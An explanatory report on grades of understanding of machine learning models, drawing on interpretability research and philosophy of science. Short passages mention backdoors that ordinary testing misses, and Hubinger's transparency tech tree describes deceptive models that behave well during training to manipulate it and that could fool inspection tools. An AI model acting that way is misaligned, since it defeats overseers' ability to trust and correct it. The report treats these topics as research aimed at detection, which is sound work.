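# Levels of understanding of machine learning models and how they are measured

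## What it means to ask how well a model is understood

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a likely next word. People can understand a model to very different degrees. Some know only what it is for and what goes into it. Others can say what certain parts of it respond to, how those parts work together, or why training produced a model of that sort. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to deepen this understanding by examining models' internal workings, but they have not settled on a common framework for describing how well a model is understood.

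A person who has a copy of a model can see everything in it and still not understand how it works. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion of them. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years, and the reader would still be unable to say why the model answers as it does. Size is only part of the difficulty, since nobody has fully explained even some networks small enough to print on a page. *Visualizing Weights*, an article about an image-recognition network, says that anyone can observe every weight and every internal signal, and that the hard part is determining what the values represent.

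*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the trace of every arithmetical step that a network f performs on an input x to produce an output y. This trace is always available, and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. The paper calls it the "straightforward explanation" and places it at the implementation level of the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. It says the trace is not usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A person can therefore lack understanding despite having complete information and a correct proof.

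### What a trained model consists of

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). The parameters θ are numbers already set using earlier data. The definition is deliberately broad and covers both Newton's law of gravitation, which has the gravitational constant as a parameter, and neural networks, the kind of model behind present-day AI systems.

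Most of the parameters in a neural network are weights. The network consists of small units arranged in layers. As the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describes, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations change.

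A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the individual weights of a large network. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that a language model's weights start at random values, and that developers supply a large amount of text and a training objective, which is to predict the next word. After each of trillions of attempts, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without learning how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly states that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

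A network of three units is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is small enough for a person to set its weights by hand. Unit A has activation 1 when the inputs add up to more than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Unit B does the same with a threshold of 1.5. The output unit subtracts B's activation from A's and returns 1 if the result is more than 0.5.

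| Inputs | A | B | Output | Output with B held at 0 | What a false account predicts with B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A component is any part of a model that someone chooses to study, such as unit A or unit B here. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that people take to represent something. Activity in A represents "at least one input is 1", and activity in B represents "both inputs are 1". In large networks, a feature is often a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of activations across many units. A circuit is a set of components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. Here, the circuit consists of A and B, the positive connection from A to the output, and the negative connection from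 B to the output. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activity or weights, made to see its effect. Holding B at 0 is an intervention that researchers call an ablation, because it removes a part, and it leaves a network that returns 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

Suppose someone instead explains the network by saying that A detects when only the first input is 1, B detects when only the second is, and the output unit returns 1 if either is active. This explanation is easy to understand and gives the right output for all four inputs, but it is false. It implies that removing B would make the network wrong on the input 0, 1 and leave it right on 1, 1. In the ablation, the network stays right on 0, 1 and goes wrong on 1, 1. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and this example shows that an explanation can give correct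 outputs without being faithful.

An explanation must be understandable and useful as well as faithful. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) treats an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. It counts a model as explainable only if the representation is accurate, the audience can understand the language, and the explanation serves its purpose. The full trace of a computation is accurate but meets neither of the other conditions. The false story about A and B is easy to understand but inaccurate, which is probably more dangerous because people are more likely to mistake it for insight. Engineers often fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the outputs of a complicated one, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) warns that people may then mistake the simple model's account for the causal mechanism.

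The same vocabulary applies to large models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received pictures of the bridge. Its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present, which was evidence against it representing bridges or landmarks in general. These findings were only correlational, but the researchers then intervened by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which showed that the feature influences the model's output.

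Interventions on large networks are rarely as easy to interpret as holding B at 0. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function. An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the part was unused. The magazine also reports that researchers can sometimes change what a model outputs about a fact by editing a different place from the one where the evidence had located it.

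### Understanding of a model, with a model and in a model

Questions about understanding in machine learning can be about how well people understand a model, how well a model helps people understand the world, or whether the model itself understands anything. Writers easily confuse these questions. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish them with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which leaves out air resistance, and gets 76%. Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because one judges the systems by their scores and the other by their internal workings.

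A person can understand LOOK-UP completely while that dispute remains open. They would also learn little about gravity from understanding the table.

Physicists are particularly interested in using models to understand the world. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what they find in the model to what they know about the subject. If researchers can inspect the patterns that one layer of an image network has learned but can't connect them to any physical quantity, the model is interpretable but not explainable. They argue that a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because people must identify something in a model before they can relate it to physics. They think an opaque model can still replace a slow simulation if it reproduces the simulation's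 results and people know, in physical terms, where the model fails.

Understanding a model and using it to understand the world require different evidence. To trust an account of a model, people must check it against the model. To draw a conclusion about the world, they also need evidence that the model tracks its subject. Philosophers of science call the lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

The levels that follow rank only what people know about a model. Whether models themselves understand anything is a separate question with its own literature, including a ranking that readers could easily mistake for this one. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual understanding, where a model has a unifying feature for a thing such as a particular bridge; state-of-the-world understanding, where it connects features into facts; and principled understanding, where a compact circuit replaces a store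 of memorised cases. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a minimum condition for a system to understand a property: it must contain an internal model that can predict that property accurately enough. A person might understand every part of a system that understands nothing, though applying these proposals requires some human understanding of the model, because people must first find its features and circuits.

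### Five levels

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. One can test for understanding in this sense, but the definition does not divide it into grades, and most knowledge of models is partial. This report uses five levels of understanding. Each is a grade of knowledge about a model, defined by what a person or method that has it can correctly say, predict or change.

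1. Purpose and inputs: the person can say what the model is for, what goes in and comes out, and how it has behaved on the inputs that people have tried.
2. Components: the person can point to parts of the model, say what each represents, and predict which new inputs will activate them.
3. Interactions: the person can say how the parts act on one another to produce a behaviour, and predict how the behaviour will change after an intervention on one of them.
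4. Formal description: the person can state in mathematics or code what the model computes, and deduce facts about it, such as its accuracy, without running it on sampled inputs.
5. Explanatory theory: the person can say why this training process produced a model of this kind, and predict what a different process would produce.

The order is provisional: it draws on several traditions, and no field has adopted it as a standard. If the scale were cumulative, so that reaching one level meant having reached all the levels below it, nobody could have a formal description of a model without knowing its components. The three-unit network casts some doubt on this. Someone who tries all four inputs can write down y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which gives the output exactly, without knowing that A and B exist. A defender of the order could reply that the formula describes only the network's behaviour, and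 that a proper formal description has to cover the mechanism too. That may be right, but then the order holds because of how the fourth level is defined, and it remains to be seen whether that definition fits what researchers have managed to do. The evidence for each level therefore has to test the order too.

People rarely understand all of a model equally well. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between the depth of a description, how much of the network it covers, and the range of tasks over which it holds. A researcher might know exactly how a language model completes one type of sentence but know little else about the model beyond its purpose. Anyone who claims to have reached a level of understanding therefore needs to state which behaviour and what range of inputs the claim applies to.

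### Why the grade matters

People rely on models to handle inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose an inspector has time to test the three-unit network only on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The results fit both the intact network and the network without unit B, because the two differ only on (1, 1). From these results alone, the inspector can only guess the output for (1, 1), but could predict it by knowing what B does and how it connects to the output.

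In a large model the missing case may be a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that ordinary testing doesn't find. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can fully capture a model's behaviour, and that accurate prediction in new situations is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding the internals. "Impossible" is too strong when the new inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. A tester who samples at random from that source can estimate the error rate well without knowing anything about the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues also report the philosopher Maya Krishnan's objection that problems such as fairness may have solutions that don't involve interpretability, and they concede that interpretability-based methods did not at the time outperform black-box methods.

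However, random testing gives no reason to expect the same error rate on different kinds of input. Predictions about those inputs are only as good as the understanding behind them, and how much understanding is needed depends on the claim. According to Sharkey and colleagues, establishing that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly would require substantial progress in both splitting networks into components and describing those components. A narrower claim could require less understanding. If researchers could list every component of a model and found none related to bioweapons, even rough descriptions of the components might justify predicting that the model cannot tell anyone how to make one.

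## What philosophers of science count as understanding

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether understanding is an ability or a kind of knowledge, which a person might have without being able to do much with it. Sharkey and colleagues take the first view, holding that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms. Philosophers also disagree about whether a false account can provide understanding. The standard for understanding has changed over time as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Greek word *episteme* meant an exceptionally high achievement for Plato and Aristotle, while people now ascribe understanding for quite modest ones.

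An invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. The network takes forty facts about each applicant, and nobody knows how it uses them. An analyst fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network's outputs. The surrogate is a decision tree that approves applicants with incomes above $40,000 and debts below $10,000, and refuses everyone else. On 1,000 past applications, it gives the same answer as the network 950 times. The analyst does not know that the network ignores income and relies on debts and postcode. In the bank's records, people with high incomes mostly live in certain postcodes.

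### Foreseeing consequences and answering what-if questions

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) ties understanding to intelligible theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. One of the paper's examples is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Anyone who knows that heat makes molecules move faster can see that heating a gas in a sealed container will make them hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise.

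Whether a theory passes this test depends partly on who is using it. According to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists value different qualities in a theory, and their skills determine which qualities make it intelligible to them. For example, one physicist may need a picture of the process, while another is content with a principle that unifies many cases.

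A full list of the bank network's weights fails De Regt's test, because nobody can tell who will get a loan just by looking at it. The tree passes easily. De Regt also requires an explanation to fit the evidence, and the tree's predictions match the network's 95% of the time. On this account, the analyst understands the network fairly well, and someone who could predict more of its behaviour with as little calculation would understand it better. That seems generous to the analyst, who is wrong about what the network uses.

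James Woodward's account is stricter. It requires an explanation to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, particularly if someone had intervened to change them. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't produce one, so the reading does not explain the storm. The tree fails the same test. Take an applicant with few debts who earns $30,000 and lives in a poor postcode. If the applicant's income rose to $50,000 and nothing else changed, the tree would switch to approval but the network would still refuse. If the applicant moved to a rich postcode on the same income, the network would approve but the tree would not. The 950 agreements did not reveal this difference because income and postcode almost always went together in the records.

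The tree also can't be used to answer questions about changes inside the network, such as an ablation, because nothing in it corresponds to a unit or a connection. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) grades a person's understanding by how many questions about the effects of changes they can answer, and how varied those questions are. People can also show understanding by controlling a thing or predicting its behaviour, though Ylikoski warns against equating understanding with prediction alone. By Ylikoski's measure, someone who can say what follows from changes to both the inputs and the components understands more than someone who can do so only for the inputs, which is roughly the difference between the third level and the first.

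### Distance from complete knowledge

Other philosophers start from an ideal and ask how far short of it a person falls. *Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp, 2015) discusses Kareem Khalifa's version, on which people understand something to the degree that they have the benefits of knowing a correct and good explanation of it. Khalifa's later work separates two ways of getting closer to the ideal. A person can grasp more of the relevant explanations and how they fit together, or can have better scientific grounds for them. The analyst does badly on both counts, because they got debts roughly right but income wrong, and did not compare the tree with any rival.

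Kelp thinks that explanations are the wrong ideal, partly because of a case from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Galileo imagined tying a heavy body to a light one. If heavier bodies fell faster, the light body would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than either body alone because it weighs more. The contradiction shows that acceleration cannot depend on mass. Lipton holds that a person who follows this argument understands why acceleration is independent of mass but has no explanation, since the argument only rules out the alternative. Kelp adds that the person has no theory either, so the case also counts against de Regt and Dieks.

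A similar argument shows that the three-unit network that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 needs an intermediate step. Suppose a single unit could do the job by multiplying the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and returning 1 when the sum exceeded a threshold t. To return 0 on the input 0, 0, it would need t ≥ 0. To return 1 on both 1, 0 and 0, 1, it would need w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t. But then it would return 1 on the input 1, 1, where the right answer is 0. A person can learn that the intermediate step is needed without finding out what A or B does, which is another reason to doubt that people must learn about a model in the order of the five levels.

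Kelp's own ideal is to know everything about a thing, with each belief based on the others that support or explain it. This includes the thing's "description" (facts about the thing itself) and its "story" (its place among other things). For a network, the description would include its weights, components and circuits, and the story would include its training. Kelp requires the beliefs to be connected because of an example in which a person learns four facts about why some litmus paper turned red, each from a different source in a different language, and never puts them together. That person understands very little despite knowing a fair amount. Someone who had memorised every weight of a network would similarly lack understanding.

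The closer someone is to the ideal, the better they understand, although Kelp gives no formula for measuring the distance. Whether someone counts as understanding a subject depends on the task. A pupil may understand the geography of Scotland by primary school standards but not by those of a committee appointing a professor. Likewise, the analyst probably knows enough to estimate for the bank how many of next month's ordinary applicants the network will approve, but doesn't know enough to tell a regulator whether it treats neighbourhoods differently.

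Kelp also separates knowledge from performance. A dyslexic student may know everything an exam covers and still be unable to complete it. This is a problem for any definition of understanding based on what people can do, including the definition of the five levels. It also means a low score in a simulatability experiment, which tests how well people predict a model's outputs, may reflect a lack of skill at the task.

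### Whether a false account can give understanding

The accounts disagree most sharply about truth. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that the crucial condition is intelligibility, not truth, so idealised and even fictional models can provide understanding. Catherine Elgin has made the best-known case for such useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but it would be odd to say that physicists would understand gases better without the law. Elgin concludes that a falsehood can be part of understanding when it highlights a feature of the real thing.

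Jonathan Kvanvig replies that a person who understands a subject can have some false beliefs at its edges, provided the central ones are true. Michael Strevens treats idealisations as a way of conveying truths. A scientist who sets the size of molecules to zero, for example, conveys that their size makes no difference to the behaviour in question. Kelp holds that understanding requires knowledge, and therefore truth. He imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants on the sea floor. The storyteller can draw many inferences from the story but has learned nothing about elephants, even if the story happens to be accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses the truth requirement separately for understanding why something happens and for understanding a whole subject, and considers weaker versions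 for the latter. Malfatti (2022) holds that ideal understanding requires truth, intelligibility, accurate representation, reasonable endorsement and fitting.

The bank's tree resembles one of Elgin's useful falsehoods, except that the analyst doesn't know where it fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law is inaccurate when a gas is dense or cold, and why. If someone established that the network uses postcode, and that income is a fair substitute for postcode in some regions but not others, the same tree would become a reasonable idealisation, even though its agreement with the network would still be 95%. Any account of a large network that people can follow will leave things out, so the five levels can require people to know roughly where their account fails, but not that the account be exactly true.

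### The feeling of understanding

Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, which is the feeling of knowing enough to stop looking. This feeling saves effort, since complete knowledge of anything would take far too long to acquire, but it is often wrong. An analyst who has it may see no need to check their understanding of a model.

In twelve studies published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how wrong people can be about their own understanding. They first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes how the instructions used a crossbow to illustrate understanding at levels 1, 4 and 7. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations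 of four of them. Ylikoski reports that they rated their understanding again after writing the explanations, after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and after reading an expert's explanation. Ratings dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

General overconfidence can't account for the result, because the illusion depended on the kind of knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that it was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and much smaller for facts and stories than for devices. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, in which people who give an extreme rating by mistake tend to give a less extreme one next time. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the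 Sciences* (2026), regression partly explains a related effect, that most non-experts overestimate their own skills, though researchers still debate how much of it regression explains. But regression raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so on its own it should not lower the average unless the experimenters had picked items with high initial ratings. When Wilson repeated the task after a week, ratings dropped again, by more than in the first session. In another of Wilson's experiments, ratings also fell for devices that participants had not explained.

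Some of the causes Keil suggests seem likely to affect people who study neural networks. People confuse what they can see in an object with what they know about it, and researchers can always see a model's weights and activations. People who learn what a part is for also tend to assume they know how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) describes a similar confusion in everyday speech, where someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants instructions for pairing it with a phone, not an explanation of radio waves. In terms of the five levels, people mistake knowledge of a model's purpose for knowledge of its interactions.

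Other people's knowledge can add to the illusion. Wilson describes an experiment in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was easily accessible. An announcement that a laboratory has explained part of a model could have the same effect on readers who never see the explanation.

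Most of these experiments tested people on everyday devices, so it is less certain that the results carry over to scientists. Ylikoski expects them to, because scientists have the same minds as everyone else and because journals give detailed rules for reporting data but almost none for presenting explanations. Scientists also have no expert answer to compare their own with. That is certainly true of neural networks, but researchers can write down what they expect an intervention to do and then carry it out. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends making this sort of commitment in advance, along with formal modelling, to help scientists discover what they do not understand.

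### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists who use a network to predict a disease often care more about the disease than the network. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that they can understand the disease without understanding the network. In Sullivan's view, the main limit on this understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it represents.

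Her argument begins with a model of segregation that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone. Explaining why real cities are segregated also required evidence that such preferences drive real moves, and researchers found only limited evidence of that some twenty years later. Knowing the path of each coin, or whether Schelling had used a computer, would have made no difference to how well the model explained real segregation.

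Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- The first identifies melanoma in pictures of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need treatment.
- The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which leaves its link to the causes of disease uncertain.
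- The third used five photographs of each person from dating websites. Given one gay and one straight person, it told them apart with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although they acknowledged that the network also tracked grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

Since the three networks are equally opaque but provide very different amounts of understanding, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty must account for the difference.

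This shows that opacity isn't the only limit on understanding, but it could still be one of them. The melanoma network helps doctors only if it responds to the mole and not to something else in the picture, and medical knowledge about moles can't establish that. Sullivan accepts that the model needs some check, and mentions saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. They can expose a network that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. But these maps provide knowledge about the model, so reducing link uncertainty can require understanding the model better. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make the related objection that Sullivan's claim is tenable for a weak kind of understanding, but not for the stronger kind that requires explanations.

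Sullivan also considers the worry that once scientists have evidence for the link, all their understanding comes from that evidence and they no longer need the model. She replies that Schelling's model would still help to explain why a population with the relevant preferences becomes segregated. She also argues that even if models are only temporary tools, scientists would not need to see inside them to understand the world better.

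Sullivan agrees that opacity is still a problem for people who want to understand the network. Her idea also applies to them, because the analyst's tree is itself a model whose target is the network. The tree's agreement with the network on past applications is weak evidence for the link between them. The analyst could get much better evidence by changing one applicant's income and running the network again.

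### Choosing between explanations of a network

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an explanation can match a network. Behavioural faithfulness requires the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires that, over a chosen set of inputs, the values sᵢ that the explanation gives for each layer i closely match the network's activations xᵢ at that layer. The tree's outputs match the network's well, but it gives no layer values to compare with the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also restrict mechanistic interpretability to explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things present in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false.

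Explanatory faithfulness alone can't identify the best explanation, because a full trace of a network's arithmetic is also faithful in this sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression. A good explanation uses regularities in the network's behaviour to describe that behaviour more briefly. They add that brevity is not enough, because a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

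In a companion paper from 2025, they propose judging rival explanations by virtues drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it makes the observations and how plausible it was beforehand. Thomas Kuhn's list of virtues includes accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing any of its details would spoil it. Proponents of the nomological tradition value explanations that appeal to general laws.

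Suppose a second analyst proposes that the bank's network uses debts and postcode. Both accounts are simple and fit the records. But the first analyst's account is easy to vary, because replacing income with education or the value of the applicant's car might lose little agreement. The second is harder to vary once someone has changed postcodes one at a time and recorded the outputs. It also has wider scope, because it covers many of the 50 applications that the tree got wrong. These virtues can conflict. A list of every postcode and its effect would be more accurate but much less simple than a general statement about rich and poor areas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity as an open problem.

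## Published hierarchies and what makes a ranking valid

Virtues such as scope and simplicity help people choose between two accounts of a network, but they don't measure how well the person with the better account understands it. Most published hierarchies don't measure this either. They list viewpoints from which people can study a system, or ways in which a system can be open to inspection, and a person can know a model well or badly in any of those respects. Some writers also claim that people must reach the levels in a certain order, which can be tested.

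### Marr's levels of analysis

David Marr's levels of analysis are the best known of these hierarchies. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1977), proposed four "nearly independent levels of description" for the nervous system. Most later versions have three, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines roughly as follows:

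- Computational theory describes the system's goal mathematically, as a transformation from inputs to outputs.
- Representation and algorithm covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other.
- Implementation covers how a physical or software medium carries out that procedure.

The goal of the three-unit network is to return 1 when exactly one input is 1. Its algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 only if the first is true and the second is false. Its implementation is the weights, the thresholds, and the computer that does the arithmetic.

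A level of analysis is a way of looking at a system, whereas a level of understanding grades how well someone understands it. A technician might know a network's goal and every detail of the chip it runs on, but not know its algorithm. A colleague might know half of the algorithm and nothing about the chip. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that Marr stressed how independent the levels were, since a software engineer does not need to know the hardware in great detail. If we can't infer much about someone's knowledge at one level from their knowledge at another, Marr's levels can't be a cumulative scale.

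The philosopher Carlos Zednik uses Marr's levels to sort questions about opaque AI systems. Questions about what a system does and why belong to the computational level, questions about how it does it to the algorithmic level, and questions about where in the system something happens to the implementation level. If the bank's network refuses an applicant, the applicant wants to know why, while an engineer repairing the network needs to know how it works and where to change it. The applicant is asking a different question, not an easier version of the engineer's, and a perfect answer to one might not help with the other.

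*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that people can apply Marr's levels to a trained network only trivially unless they have some interpretation of its internals. They can call its activations the representations and its entire computation the algorithm. This gives them an answer at every level but makes them no better at predicting what the network will do. A few earlier machine learning papers applied the levels to the learning process instead.

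Poggio thinks learning deserves its own level, and the revised list places learning and development above computation, and evolution above learning. Someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it will use. Poggio reports that some researchers consider this kind of knowledge an adequate explanation alone, but thinks full understanding requires all the levels. Poggio also calls any complete list of levels arbitrary. As an example of how standards for understanding change, Poggio says biologists were once satisfied to identify the gene responsible for a disease, but now expect an account of the chemical network it belongs to.

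Poggio printed two colleagues' objections to the new levels. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, which would make it a separate subject of analysis rather than a higher level of the same one. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the level of learning or evolution without changing what "level" means.

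Their objections also apply to the five levels of understanding. The levels of components, interactions and formal description concern the trained model, while explanatory theory concerns the process that produced it. A person might therefore have a good theory of training and know little about any particular model, so it would be misleading to call such a theory the highest grade of understanding of the model.

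### Kinds of transparency

The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton defines simulatability as a property of the model alone, whereas the results of simulatability experiments also depend on the explanation participants receive.

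A model can have any of these properties without the others. In a linear model that adds up 10,000 weighted measurements, each weight may have a clear meaning, and mathematicians can often prove what training will produce, but nobody could do the sum in their head. A network of three units is easy to work through by hand, but if a training algorithm set its weights, its units might not represent anything people have a word for.

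The same term can also mean different things. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) presents simulatability and decomposability as levels of understanding, but treats simulatability as understanding a whole model within a unified theory. Its example is a class of networks that mathematicians can derive as solutions to the problem of fitting a smooth function to data points. Someone could know that result but be unable to work through one large network of this kind, so the network would be simulatable in the survey's sense but not in Lipton's. According to Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, what interpretability is depends on what explanation and understanding are, so shared vocabulary alone is unlikely to resolve such differences.

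The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency differently, with scientific computing in mind. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data. For example, if a chip rounds numbers incorrectly, someone who knows the algorithm and the code perfectly will still predict the wrong output. The five levels leave out run transparency because they treat a model as a fixed function.

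### Hierarchies that claim an order

*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) grades explanations on a scale from 0 to 4, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at level 0 has no explicit explanation. Level 1 adds one, level 2 adds alternative explanations, level 3 adds knowledge of the person receiving the explanation, and level 4 adds interaction with that person.

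The scale is cumulative only because each level is defined to include every attribute of the levels below it, and real systems may not follow that order. For example, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions without knowing anything about the person asking. Accuracy is not one of the attributes, so a system could reach level 4 by discussing the analyst's false decision tree with each of the bank's customers. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn readers not to infer that a system with a dialogue component is better than one without.

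Evan Hubinger based *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) on a distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some part of a model, such as what one component does. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere. Hubinger wanted to know which tools are needed to rule out a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well during training because it understands the training process and is trying to manipulate it.

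The tree has eight nodes. Three cover parts of models: inspecting a finished model, following how training produced it, and building tools that remain reliable when training rewards a model for looking good to those tools. Three more cover the same abilities for whole models that are not deceptive. The other two cover deceptive models. There, Hubinger combines inspection with following the training, because he suspects that people can understand deceptive models only by watching them develop.

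Hubinger claims that each node requires the nodes leading to it. For instance, to understand how a model changes, people must understand it at at least one point in training. Hubinger therefore places understanding the training process soon after understanding parts of a model and before understanding everything in it. The five levels instead put explanatory theory last. Poggio's view conflicts with both orders because it allows people to understand learning without knowing which algorithms learning produces.

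Hubinger and Poggio could both be right, because people ask different questions about training. A person must know that a component exists to explain why training produced it, but they may not need to look inside a model to predict how accurate it will become if it trains on twice as much data.

Hubinger also expects researchers to solve parts of different levels in different orders, and thinks they can work directly on worst-case transparency without finishing the earlier levels. On this view, progress on lower levels mainly speeds up progress on higher ones. This is more plausible than claiming that each level requires the ones below it, but it also means that a few exceptions would not refute the order.

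The closest published match to the five levels comes from biology. *From FAIR to CURE* (Sauro, Agmon and colleagues, 2025) proposes guidelines for making computer models of living systems credible, understandable, reproducible and extensible. The paper includes a pyramid with six layers: the model's purpose, inputs and outputs; its components; their interactions; a mathematical description; a way to evaluate the model; and a general theory. All but the evaluation layer correspond closely to the five levels.

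Sauro and colleagues wrote their guidelines for mechanistic models, which describe a system's physical parts and the processes between them, and explicitly excluded models learned from data alone. Their order suits people who are building a model. A biologist can decide what a model of a cell is for, list the proteins, say how they affect one another and then write the equations. People who study a trained network start with the equations, in the form of its weights, and must work backwards to find meaningful components. The order in which biologists build models is therefore weak evidence about the order in which people come to understand neural networks.

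### How to test whether levels are cumulative

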